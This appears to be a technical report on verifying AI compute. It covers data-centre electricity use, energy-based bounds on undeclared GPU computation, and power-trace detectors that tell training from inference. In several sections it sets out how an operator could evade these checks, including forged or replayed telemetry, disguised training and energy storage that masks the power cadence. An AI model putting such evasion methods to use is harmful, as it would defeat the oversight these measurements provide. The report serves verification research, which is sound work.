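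Whether more efficient chips reduce total energy use depends on what else gets cheaper. If a chip's energy per operation halves but its price stays the same, the cost of an operation falls by only 3.5%, because electricity is 7% of the total. Even if each 1% drop in price increased use by 2%, people would use about 7% more computation, and total energy use would fall by 46%. If the hardware cost per operation also halved, the price of computing would halve, use would quadruple with the same price sensitivity, and total energy use would double.

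An operator short of power already has more work than its site can do, so it uses the power it saves to do more of that work. Meta, for instance, used the power it saved on each GPU to run more GPUs.

The IEA's figures show how quickly AI use can outgrow energy savings. Energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The number of users at major providers tripled over the past year, and many people moved to reasoning, video and agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). These can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. The figures don't measure how much of the growth came from cheaper operations, known as the rebound effect. Models also became more capable, which would have increased demand anyway, and the electricity total includes training.

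Mytton recalls that in the 2010s digital services grew rapidly while data centres' electricity use rose much more slowly, because companies moved work from inefficient server rooms into large, well-run cloud sites. AI companies start in such sites, so they can't repeat that gain. At a PUE of 1.14, removing all the overhead of cooling and power delivery would save only 12% of a site's electricity. Further savings have to come from chips, software and smaller models. Mytton expects that the incentive to cut costs will keep consumption below the most extreme forecasts, but he notes that cheaper inference will raise total electricity use if demand responds strongly enough.

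### The United States, China, Europe and the Gulf

The United States, China and Europe together use about 85% of the world's data-centre electricity. AI computing is more concentrated. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the United States hosts about 75% of the computing power counted in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China about 15%. That study covers only a fraction of the world's machines.

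China has much less trouble with power. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured the country's AI centres and wrote that people there treated electricity as a given (Fortune, 2025). China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of China's new capacity, so the gap in energy delivered is smaller than the gap in capacity.

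China has plentiful electricity but not the largest AI sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The supply of advanced chips seems to limit China more than electricity does, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the view that electricity alone limits AI growth.

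Europe's queues are more like those in the United States. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need a total of 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology. As in Texas, many of the proposed projects may never open.

Gulf states have energy and money to invest, but most of their largest projects are still only planned. Saudi Arabia's Neom development signed a $5 billion agreement with the developer DataVolt for a 1.5 GW campus, whose first 300 MW should open in 2028, according to Epoch AI data. At Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost $75 billion, so the agreement pays for only a small part of it. The war in Iran has added another risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global expansion of AI computing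 but could disrupt Gulf investment in it.

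## How much computation a power meter can account for

In the A100 experiment described earlier, fp16 matrix multiplication used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. One kilowatt-hour of that work could therefore represent between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18 operations. Even with a perfect meter, a verifier could know the number of operations only to within a factor of two, before accounting for the chip's idle power.

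Kimpson and colleagues reduce this uncertainty to a single number, β. It is the largest amount of undeclared compute consistent with an energy reading, divided by the most operations the chip could have done in the same time in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the chip could have done undeclared work equal to a tenth of its capacity without making the reading look wrong. β can be greater than 1, because capacity is counted in the declared format and undeclared operations may use a faster one. An A100, for example, is twice as fast in int8 as in fp16.

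The calculation assumes that the meter is exact, that nobody has tampered with it, and that all the declared work ran in the declared format. The verifier can't confirm the last assumption from power readings, so it needs another check.

Random errors in a real meter would average out over a long measurement, but β would stay the same, so a month of readings covers 30 times as much capacity as a day and leaves room for 30 times as many undeclared operations.

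### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Suppose the operator declares D operations over a period T. The total energy is

E = r_d × D + r_u × U + E_idle

where r_d is the energy per declared operation, U is the number of undeclared operations, r_u is the energy each of them uses, and E_idle is the energy the chip would have used without computing anything. The verifier knows E and D, but knows r_d and E_idle only to within a range.

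An honest run could use as much as r_high × D plus the highest plausible idle energy, so the verifier can object only to a reading above that total. The declared work might have used as little as r_low × D plus the lowest plausible idle energy. The difference between these totals is energy that the verifier can't account for. Dividing it by the energy of the cheapest undeclared operation gives the largest possible number of such operations:

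U ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE_idle] ÷ r_u

Dividing again by the chip's capacity, F × T, where F is its peak speed in the declared format, gives a straight line:

energy limit = s × h + b

- h is the declared utilisation, D ÷ (F × T).
- s is the spread in energy per declared operation divided by the energy of the cheapest undeclared one, (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_u.
- b is the uncertainty in idle power in the same units, ΔP_idle ÷ (r_u × F).

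The limit rises with h because each declared operation adds to the uncertainty about the energy.

Undeclared operations also need time on the chip. The declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If the chip runs g times as fast in the undeclared format as in the declared one, then

capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

β is the smaller of the two limits. One rises with h and the other falls, so β is largest where they meet, at h = (g − b) ÷ (s + g). At that point

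worst-case β = g(s + b) ÷ (s + g)

The operator decides how much work to declare, so a verifier who wants a guarantee has to use this worst case.

### The numbers for an A100

For declared fp16 work and undeclared int8 work, the inputs are:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| Cheapest undeclared operation | 0.51 pJ |
| Uncertainty in idle power | 41.2 W |
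| Peak fp16 speed | 312 × 10^12 operations per second |
| Speed of int8 relative to fp16, g | 2 |

These give s = 1.09 ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 and b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 × 10^12 per second) = 0.26. The worst case is

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

at a declared utilisation of 42%. Over ten seconds at that utilisation, the declared work comes to 1.3 × 10^15 operations. Its energy is uncertain by 1,430 J, and the idle energy by another 410 J. At 0.51 pJ each, 1,840 J is enough for 3.6 × 10^15 undeclared operations, compared with the chip's fp16 capacity of 3.1 × 10^15.

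| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

Above 42% utilisation, the meter adds nothing to what the verifier could work out from the declared operations and the chip's peak speed. The worst case is also close to ordinary practice, since the European Commission's training example assumes 50% utilisation, where β is 1.0.

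The result depends heavily on what the verifier knows about the number formats. If the verifier knows that any undeclared work would also be in fp16, g falls to 1, the cheapest operation rises to 0.76 pJ and β falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for frontier training, which they think int8 can't yet support. If the verifier couldn't confirm the format of the declared work, energy per declared operation could be from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ. That would make s about 37, and the energy reading would rule out almost nothing.

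Using the A100's published peak speeds makes β somewhat too large. In the experiments, the card reached 247 × 10^12 operations per second in fp16 and 308 × 10^12 in int8, so int8 was only 1.25 times as fast. With those speeds, β is 0.91.

### Idle power and the energy of one more operation

The 41.2 W figure comes from an experiment on an A100 in five idle states:

- before any program had opened the GPU
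- with a program loaded
- with the program's data in GPU memory as well
- immediately after heavy work
- after a minute of cooling down

Kimpson and colleagues took five readings in each of five states. The lowest was 62.9 W, on a card that no program had opened, and the highest was 96.2 W, just after heavy work. They widened this range by 5% at each end, to 59.8–101.0 W, to allow for error in the card's energy counter.

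Power was at its highest only briefly, falling from 96.2 W to 76.5 W over the five readings taken after the heavy work. Comparing the median power of each state instead would reduce the uncertainty to 23.9 W, but β would fall only to about 1.11, because most of β comes from the energy per declared operation.

Idle power also varies from card to card. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) tested a version of the A100 with a lower power rating and measured 53.7 W with no program loaded and 80.0 W with one. Another A100 drew about 105 W with a program loaded. If a verifier had to allow for all these values, with the same 5% margin, the uncertainty would be about 60 W instead of 41.2 W. On an H100, loading a program raised idle power from 71.8 W to 121.7 W.

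Once a program was loaded, the amount of data in memory changed the power draw by less than 1 W. A verifier would therefore need to know whether a program is loaded, but not how much data it has in memory.

GPUs often sit idle with a program loaded. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs of six models at a university for 31 days. On all six models, an idle GPU drew much more power with a program loaded than without one. One L40S drew about 110 W with a program loaded and 35 W without. Idle periods with a program loaded made up 19.7% of the time jobs were running and 10.7% of the energy they used.

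To find the energy of an additional operation, Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use over ten-second windows. Each window contained the same block of fp16 work, which kept the card busy 30% of the time. They added matrix multiplications in six amounts, from none to 48% of the window, and ran each amount five times. Total energy rose almost exactly linearly with the number of added operations, by 0.53 pJ per operation for int8 and 0.77 pJ for fp16.

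The calculation uses the lower ends of the statistical error ranges, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, because a lower energy per undeclared operation gives a larger and therefore safer β. Dividing the energy of the added work by its number of operations would have given a result 0.26 pJ higher for int8 and 0.39 pJ higher for fp16, because it would have included power the card draws anyway.

The bound assumes that each undeclared operation adds at least a fixed amount of energy. The straight-line relationship in the experiment supports this assumption for the matrix multiplications that Kimpson and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show that every kind of operation uses at least 0.51 pJ.

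### The measured lower figure

The figure of 1.16 combines the least favourable value of every input, and a real chip may not be able to reach all of them at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also looked for an amount of undeclared compute that could be shown to go undetected in a reading. On another A100, they compared pairs of ten-second runs. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used closely matched total energy, but only one included extra operations. A run passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average for runs without the extra operations.

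| Declared utilisation | Additional operations, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.29 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 |

At 21.6% utilisation, the formula gives 0.72, so the true value for that card and utilisation lies between 0.41 and 0.72. The worst case over all utilisations lies between 0.41 and 1.16, assuming the measured energy ranges are wide enough. The 0.41 result passed narrowly, since the repeat that used the most energy was 0.86% below the threshold.

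The lower figure is the stronger evidence that power alone is a weak check. It doesn't depend on every input being at its extreme at once, and it still leaves room for undeclared compute equal to two fifths of the chip's capacity.

Part of the gap between the figures comes from running time. The experiment's programs were slower than the published peaks, so above about 24% utilisation the work no longer fitted into ten seconds. Limiting the formula to utilisation up to that level gives a maximum of about 0.77. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer this maximum as a bound, because faster programs could fit in more work.

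### Conditions that lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then add conditions one at a time, each on top of those before it:

| Added condition | Input that changes | β |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier can confirm the format of the declared work | Declared range is 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed | Width of that range falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
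| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy as the measured transformer blocks | Cheapest operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Idle power is that of a card with a program and data loaded | Idle uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

If the verifier re-ran the declared work on its own hardware, it could measure the energy directly instead of allowing for every possible set of data. Some uncertainty would remain because no two machines are identical. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ between the operator's machine and the verifier's, because A100s of the same model agreed to within 2% to 3%. A difference of 0.2 pJ, which they use to illustrate hardware from different makers, would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54. They haven't measured the differences between chip generations, firmware versions or cooling systems.

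Even if the verifier's hardware matched the operator's exactly, β would be about 0.26, because idle power would still be uncertain. Idle power therefore matters much more at this stage than it did before. Vadari's measurements suggest an idle-power uncertainty of 60 W, which would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.45.

The fall to 0.071 depends on what the undeclared work is. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues converted the weights of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, to int8 and ran the layer on real text. They measured the energy of additional blocks by the same method, in two configurations with different proportions of int8 matrix multiplication and fp16 attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another). Each added operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration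 and 3.21 pJ in the other.

They present this as a case study and don't claim that all useful work uses at least 2.53 pJ per operation. In their own fp16 measurements, large matrix multiplications on random numbers used no more than 2.19 pJ per operation, even with a share of the card's idle power included. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a transformer's arithmetic, so the block's higher figure may partly reflect how they programmed it. If the true minimum for useful work were half that figure, β at this stage would be about 0.14 instead of 0.071.

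The last condition excludes idle readings taken when no program has opened the card. The declared work keeps a program and its data on the card, so the lowest relevant idle reading rises from 62.9 to 73.4 W. With the same 5% margin, the idle range becomes 69.7 to 101.0 W. By itself, this change would lower β only from the original 1.16 to 1.12, but once the other conditions hold, it lowers β from 0.071 to 0.059.

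Idle power still accounts for about 70% of that 0.059. A trusted on-site reading of the card's idle power would leave only the meter's margin of error and bring β down to about 0.030.

If the undeclared work were known to be in fp16, β at the re-running stage would fall from 0.34 to 0.23. This assumption can't be combined with the int8 transformer figure, because the two require different values for the same input.

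### The chip's clock

All the figures from 0.34 down require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no deployable method yet provides this. Voltage changes with clock speed, so the energy per operation will differ if the verifier re-runs the work at a different clock speed from the operator's.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that voltage can change the energy per operation by a factor of 1.5, so work that uses 2.19 pJ per operation at the highest voltage would use 1.46 pJ at the lowest. The formula then gives a β of about 0.99, so re-running the work without knowing the clock speed would achieve little.

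The A100 in the experiment stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz throughout the main tests. According to *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026), an A100's clock can be set as low as 210 MHz. The experiment therefore covered only the top of the range and couldn't test the factor of 1.5.

This also means that a β of 1.16 may be too low for an operator who can choose the clock speed. If a lower voltage cut both the lowest declared energy and the lowest energy per undeclared operation by a factor of 1.5, β would rise to about 1.5. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because fewer operations can run in the available time at a slower clock speed.

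Measurements on other GPUs confirm that clock speed affects energy use. In *GreenLLM* (2025), processing prompts used the least energy at around 0.9 to 1.0 GHz and more on either side. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured large matrix multiplications and similar programs on NVIDIA's B200 at its 1,000 W power limit. Assuming a fixed energy per FLOP gave an average error of 5.9% and a maximum of 25%, even though the programs ran within a narrow range of clock speeds.

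Liu and colleagues also built a model that includes the voltage at each clock speed and counts arithmetic operations and data transfers separately. Its average error was 0.69% and its maximum was 2.4%. An error of 2.4% on 2.19 pJ is about 0.05 pJ, the same as the difference that Kimpson and colleagues assume between two machines. Their assumption therefore looks attainable for a verifier with good information about the chip. But the B200 model relies on the chip's own event counters, which the operator controls.

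Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to establish the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't alter, the data centre could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the electromagnetic signals the circuits emit at the clock frequency. None of these methods is ready for use with an operator who might want to mislead the verifier.

The verifier would also need a continuous record rather than occasional checks, because an A100 takes only 8.4 milliseconds on average to change its clock speed, according to the frequency-tuning study.

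Clock speed alone may not determine the voltage on every card. Liu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 switches between two relationships of voltage to clock speed depending on temperature. A verifier would also need to know the temperature, or allow for both relationships.

Re-running the work at a known clock speed also requires knowing where the chip kept its data. The data's location made a difference of only 4% in the A100's large matrix multiplications, but it could matter much more when a model generates text for one user.

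### From one card to a data centre

All of these measurements come from one model of GPU in one cluster, using the card's own energy counter. NVIDIA has published no accuracy figure for that counter, so Kimpson and colleagues took their 5% margin from its documentation for much older cards. But the margin agrees with the typical error that Yang and colleagues found on newer cards. The formula applies to other chips, but each would need its own measurements of s and b.

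An off-chip meter would also measure fans, processors and conversion losses, all of which vary. On the four-H100 server that Kocher and colleagues tested, the power not recorded by the component counters rose by 158 W, or about 40 W per GPU, between idle and a stress test. If a verifier couldn't predict any of that change, and the same change occurred on an A100 server, the uncertainty in idle power would roughly double. The lowest β would rise from 0.059 to about 0.11.

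Off-chip tests so far have tried to identify what kind of work a GPU is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this by clamping a probe around an H200's supply cable. The probe measures current instead of power and misses whatever the GPU draws through its motherboard slot, so the results don't show how accurately an external meter could count operations.

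The formula uses only total energy. It lets energy per operation and idle power change freely from one moment to the next, so the shape of the power curve adds no information about the total computation. On real chips, these values can change only so fast, and a chip can do only so many operations at any moment. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled these limits could use a detailed power record to narrow the bound further, but they haven't calculated by how much.

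They also leave open how to calculate β for a whole data centre. Its chips share cooling and power supplies but may run at different utilisations and use different number formats, so β would depend on how the declared work is spread among them.

25,000 A100s running for 100 days have an fp16 capacity of about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If the single-card results held for every chip, a β of 1.16 would leave room for 7.8 × 10^25 undeclared operations, almost eight times the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A β of 0.34 would leave room for 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold, and a β of 0.059 would leave room for 4.0 × 10^24, less than half of it.

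## Telling training from inference by power draw

A large undeclared training run could go undetected if only total energy is measured, partly because the total doesn't show how power draw changed over time. Training and inference draw power in different patterns. Four studies published between June and November 2026 test whether an outside party could use those patterns to detect undeclared training.

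### What training looks like on a meter

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues measured GPU power every 100 ms during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In their recordings, the forward pass appears as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as a longer stretch of more variable power.

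Training takes about three times as much energy per token as a forward pass. That difference is little help to a verifier who doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic can also mislead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) examined 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, mostly inference, and in 101 of them this ratio fell within the range for training.

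The weight update is more distinctive because it causes a brief dip in power that does not occur in inference. The chip reads and rewrites every weight it is training but does only a few operations on each, so the update is memory-bound and draws less power.

In a large training run, the GPUs work in step, so their regular power swings add up. If 10,000 GPUs each swing by 200 W in step, the site's power swings by 2 MW. If they swing independently, most of the rises and falls cancel, and the typical swing grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, to about 20 kW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the effect in measurements of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their power followed a square wave, with regular drops on all eight.

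The regular swing in power draw during training can almost vanish on a single chip, because a lone GPU has no others to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues found a swing of only a few watts on a busy A100 drawing about 370 W.

Power draw is usually less regular during inference than during training. A busy service adds and removes requests at every step, so its power varies without a fixed rhythm. But Wang and colleagues found that inference power can also follow a regular cycle. When a fixed number of requests start together and produce answers of similar length, they finish together, and power rises and falls with a period close to the time one request takes. If a request takes about a second, the cycle is similar to that of training.

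### The chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA's software provides, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as rendering and scientific simulation.

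They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average, the spread and how strongly a signal repeats. A random forest (a vote among several hundred decision trees) then learned from labelled examples to tell training from everything else. On runs it had not learned from, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the windows that came from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

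The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on data from eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. But classifiers trained on data from a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, so a verifier would need examples from a range of chips.

All of this depends on the counter readings being genuine. A cloud company that monitors a customer can reasonably trust the readings, because the customer controls only its own programs. An operator that owns the chips could send invented values, or replay readings from an approved job, and no improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want hardware that protects the counters from tampering and signs the data it sends to the verifier. The hardware would also have to check that nobody had replaced the monitoring program.

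An external meter could expose some forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's GPU power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 W for each watt the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 W. Some disguised training also made the CPU work much harder, adding roughly 100 W or more at the wall that the GPU's counters didn't record. But a wall meter can't confirm the other eight counters.

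### A probe on the supply cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a sensor that a verifier could own, around the cables supplying one H200. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, so it measures fluctuations rather than the steady level. As long as nobody tampers with the coil, the operator can change its signal only by changing what the GPU does.

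They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI programs or an idle GPU. The AI work used 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. One random forest separated AI from other work, and a second separated training from inference. The forests used 30 features, mostly the shares of the signal in different frequency bands, and none depended on the signal's absolute strength.

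The method was right 97% of the time on models that the forests had not learned from, compared with 55% for labelling every trace as training. The very high sampling rate mattered little, because almost all of the AI signal lies below 20 kHz. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% as Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to 38,000 samples a second, so a verifier could probably use simpler recording equipment.

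The recordings were simpler than real use. Each trace contained one program running in a loop, and every training trace included at least one complete weight update. The inference traces contained only prompt processing. Its close resemblance to the forward pass of training makes the comparison demanding, but a real service also spends much of its time generating tokens. The method also requires physical access to the inside of the servers to place a probe on every monitored GPU.

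### Comparison with recorded work

Both classifiers need examples of training, and they detect disguised training best when they have examples of that too. Kimpson tested a method that learns only from recordings of an operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different.

The experiment used the same kind of probe on an H200, with a small language model of 168 million parameters, and produced 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random values of random features. An unusual window ends up on its own after only a few splits, so the number of splits gives a score for how unusual it is. Kimpson built the forest from recordings of token generation, prompt processing and idling, then set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of generation and idling. The monitor checked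 a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In a continuous test on a separate day, it also caught all 188 episodes of training placed among declared inference, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds. (In 47 of the episodes an alarm was already active at the start, and Kimpson counted these as caught.)

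The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. Only 28 minutes were token generation, and none was prompt processing. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.3 an hour during token generation, at 95% confidence.

The reference recordings also have to be complete and free of manipulation. When they left out a type of declared work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while that work ran, so a verifier would notice the mistake. Other faults give no such warning. With one incomplete reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Training during the recording can cause the same failure, so the verifier has to control how the operator's chips are used while it records.

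The verifier can test a monitor by running known training on the chip. The monitor with the silent fault flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while the working one flagged them all. A monitor with a subtler fault could still pass this test. The reference recordings also need to cover several days, because a monitor using about four minutes of one session as its reference flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

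An alarm from this method indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. That suits an agreement under which the operator has to declare everything, and Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry without proving a violation. A company that serves many models and often changes them would constantly need new recordings, and the experiment didn't test the method with a long list of declared work.

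Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published traces and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training flagged 100% of the declared prompt processing as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one run of hidden training. The rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on the original traces, compared with 97% for the original, so the replication is imperfect. The result still suggests that a classifier trained to catch disguised training can wrongly flag legitimate work from a different set-up.

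### One meter for a whole site

A single meter on a site's power feed would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson and colleagues tested the single-meter approach on simulated power data. They simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model of power swings, adding a slowly drifting cadence, and simulated inference with their own model. In each simulation, one main job, either training or inference, takes 90% of the site's peak AI power. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest.

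Training steps repeat about once a second, so training can be detected by looking for a strong power signal at one frequency. This method is less reliable when the step time drifts, which happens when a GPU overheats or a network link becomes congested. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% of runs whose cadence typically wandered by 0.4 Hz.

Kimpson and colleagues instead track the frequency as it moves. They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, which is long enough to separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart. In each frame, they measure the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Contrast is the natural logarithm of the strength at one frequency divided by the median strength in the frame. A path picks one frequency in each frame, and its score is

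score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Each move to the next frequency carries a one-point penalty, so the path follows a drifting signal only if the signal is strong enough to offset it. There are 23^36 possible paths, but the program avoids checking them all by keeping only the best path to each frequency in each frame, a method known as the Viterbi algorithm. The tracker reports training if the best score exceeds a threshold, about 0.91 for a 1% false-alarm rate. One example of simulated inference scored 0.73.

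At that threshold the tracker found every training run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift, and 96% of runs with 1.5 Hz. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading was a one-second average, because averaging over a whole cycle of a 1 Hz cadence cancels it out. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter lets fast cadences appear as false, slower ones. A meter that filters these out, as many do, would need about 3.4 readings a second.

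Some real training runs would fall outside the tracker's range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers training steps of one to ten seconds, which repeat at 0.1 to 1 Hz. Steps longer than about 3.3 seconds repeat below the tracker's 0.3 Hz lower limit. A verifier could lower this limit but would then need longer frames.

Other regular loads can look like training. In further simulations, Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate classifiers on a cycling power controller, a repeating non-AI program and inference with a regular rhythm. Each classifier labelled these loads as training at least 97% of the time. Training could also be missed at an honest site, because energy storage that protects the grid from power swings could hide the cadence from the meter. The verifier could then move the meter to the chips' side of the storage, or measure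 the power flowing in and out of the storage.

### Disguised training

All four studies also tested their detectors on training that an operator had altered to avoid detection. The table gives detection rates for kinds of disguise that each detector had not learned from.

| Method | Most disguises | Hardest disguises | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | 59–100% | 43–87% | Not measured |
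| Current probe | At least 99% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added check for the weight update | 28–69% less training per hour |
| Comparison with recorded work | At least 99.9% | Not tested | Not measured |
| Site meter (simulated) | At least 76% of five-minute windows | 27–45% of five-minute windows | 93–267% more compute in the hardest cases |

For the on-chip counters, detection rates were lowest against attackers who had studied the classifier's inner workings. After training on examples of the same attacks, the classifier caught them all. The high figure for recorded work is less reassuring than it looks, because Kimpson didn't test the type of disguise that lowered detection most in the two earlier studies, and the simulated operator didn't adapt its methods to the monitor.

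The overheads in the table use different measures. Losing 28% to 69% of training speed means using about 39% to 226% more GPU time to process the same number of tokens. The site-meter range is the extra computation needed to reach the same quality, and it comes from a model of only 30 million parameters. Kimpson and colleagues found that better tuning reduced the lower end of that range from 93% to 81%.

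At 93% overhead, the 370 GWh training run worked out earlier would take about 710 GWh, and the 946 MW site would need 31 days instead of 16. That is expensive, but an operator with enough chips and a strong reason to hide the training might accept it. A site with large energy storage might avoid this overhead, since storage flattens the load without slowing the training.

Missing most five-minute windows matters less when a run lasts for weeks, because evidence from many windows can be combined. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that scored at least as high. They convert p into a factor, 1/(2√p), and multiply the factors together as the windows arrive. They raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

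If the windows are independent, the factor averages no more than 1 under honest inference, so the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. A training window that scores higher than all 5,000 inference windows contributes a factor of about 35, and two such windows are enough to trigger an alarm after ten minutes. Against the most effective disguise, the test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up over time, so this test wouldn't catch them however long the verifier watched.

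### False alarms across 10,000 chips

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 chips for 30 days, and none of them does any undeclared training. The published error rates imply the following numbers of false alarms:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Amount monitored | False alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | 3.06% per 30-second window | 864 million windows | 26 million |
| Comparison with recorded work | 1 in 8.8 hours | 7.2 million chip-hours | about 820,000 |
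| Site meter, each window separately | 1% per five-minute window | 8,640 windows | 86 |
| Site meter, windows combined over a day | 0.1% per day | 30 days | 0.03 |

The first row comes to 88 false alarms per chip per day. If 1% of the chips are training, the classifier would correctly flag about 8.5 million windows and wrongly flag about 26 million. Only a quarter of its flags would be right, even though it would classify 97% of all windows correctly.

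Rahman and Tajdari point out that a verifier can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more training. The verifier could also look for many chips that trigger the classifier at once. If errors were independent, the classifier would flag about 306 chips at an honest site in any window, give or take 17. A training run on 1,000 chips would raise that to about 1,260, far more than chance could plausibly explain. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Chips that run the same inference program would tend to trigger the classifier together, and the verifier would have to learn to recognise each such program.

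The figure for recorded work is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. To show with 95% confidence that 10,000 chips would produce no more than one false alarm a month, a verifier would need to record about 22 million chip-hours of declared work without an alarm, or three months on all 10,000 chips.

The site meter performs best here because one instrument replaces 10,000 separate detectors. Its figures depend on real inference resembling the simulated inference. If one of the site's legitimate loads had a steady cycle of about a second, the meter could raise a false alarm every day.

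### Conditions that remain untested

No study has used an outside meter to detect training at a real multi-GPU site. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight GPUs, and both probe experiments used one GPU. The site-meter study relies on a model of training that its developers could compare with real facilities only in general terms, because operators keep detailed power measurements private. Wang and colleagues plan to add multi-server training and whole-facility readings to their public dataset, which would allow a better test.

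Real sites also run many jobs at once. If an agreement allows fine-tuning, or training below a certain size, detecting a training cadence doesn't show that the operator has broken the rules. The verifier would also need to know how much computation the run used, and Kimpson and colleagues showed that total energy only loosely limits that amount.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify because it mixes training with inference. None of the four studies reports a test on reinforcement learning of a language model. Suppose a run alternates between four minutes of generating attempts at a task and one minute of updating the weights. About 80% of five-second recordings would fall within the generating phase, and those would probably look like inference. If separate GPUs do the generating, a probe on one of them might never record a weight update. The recorded-work method might not help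 either, since the generating GPUs could look just like a declared inference service.

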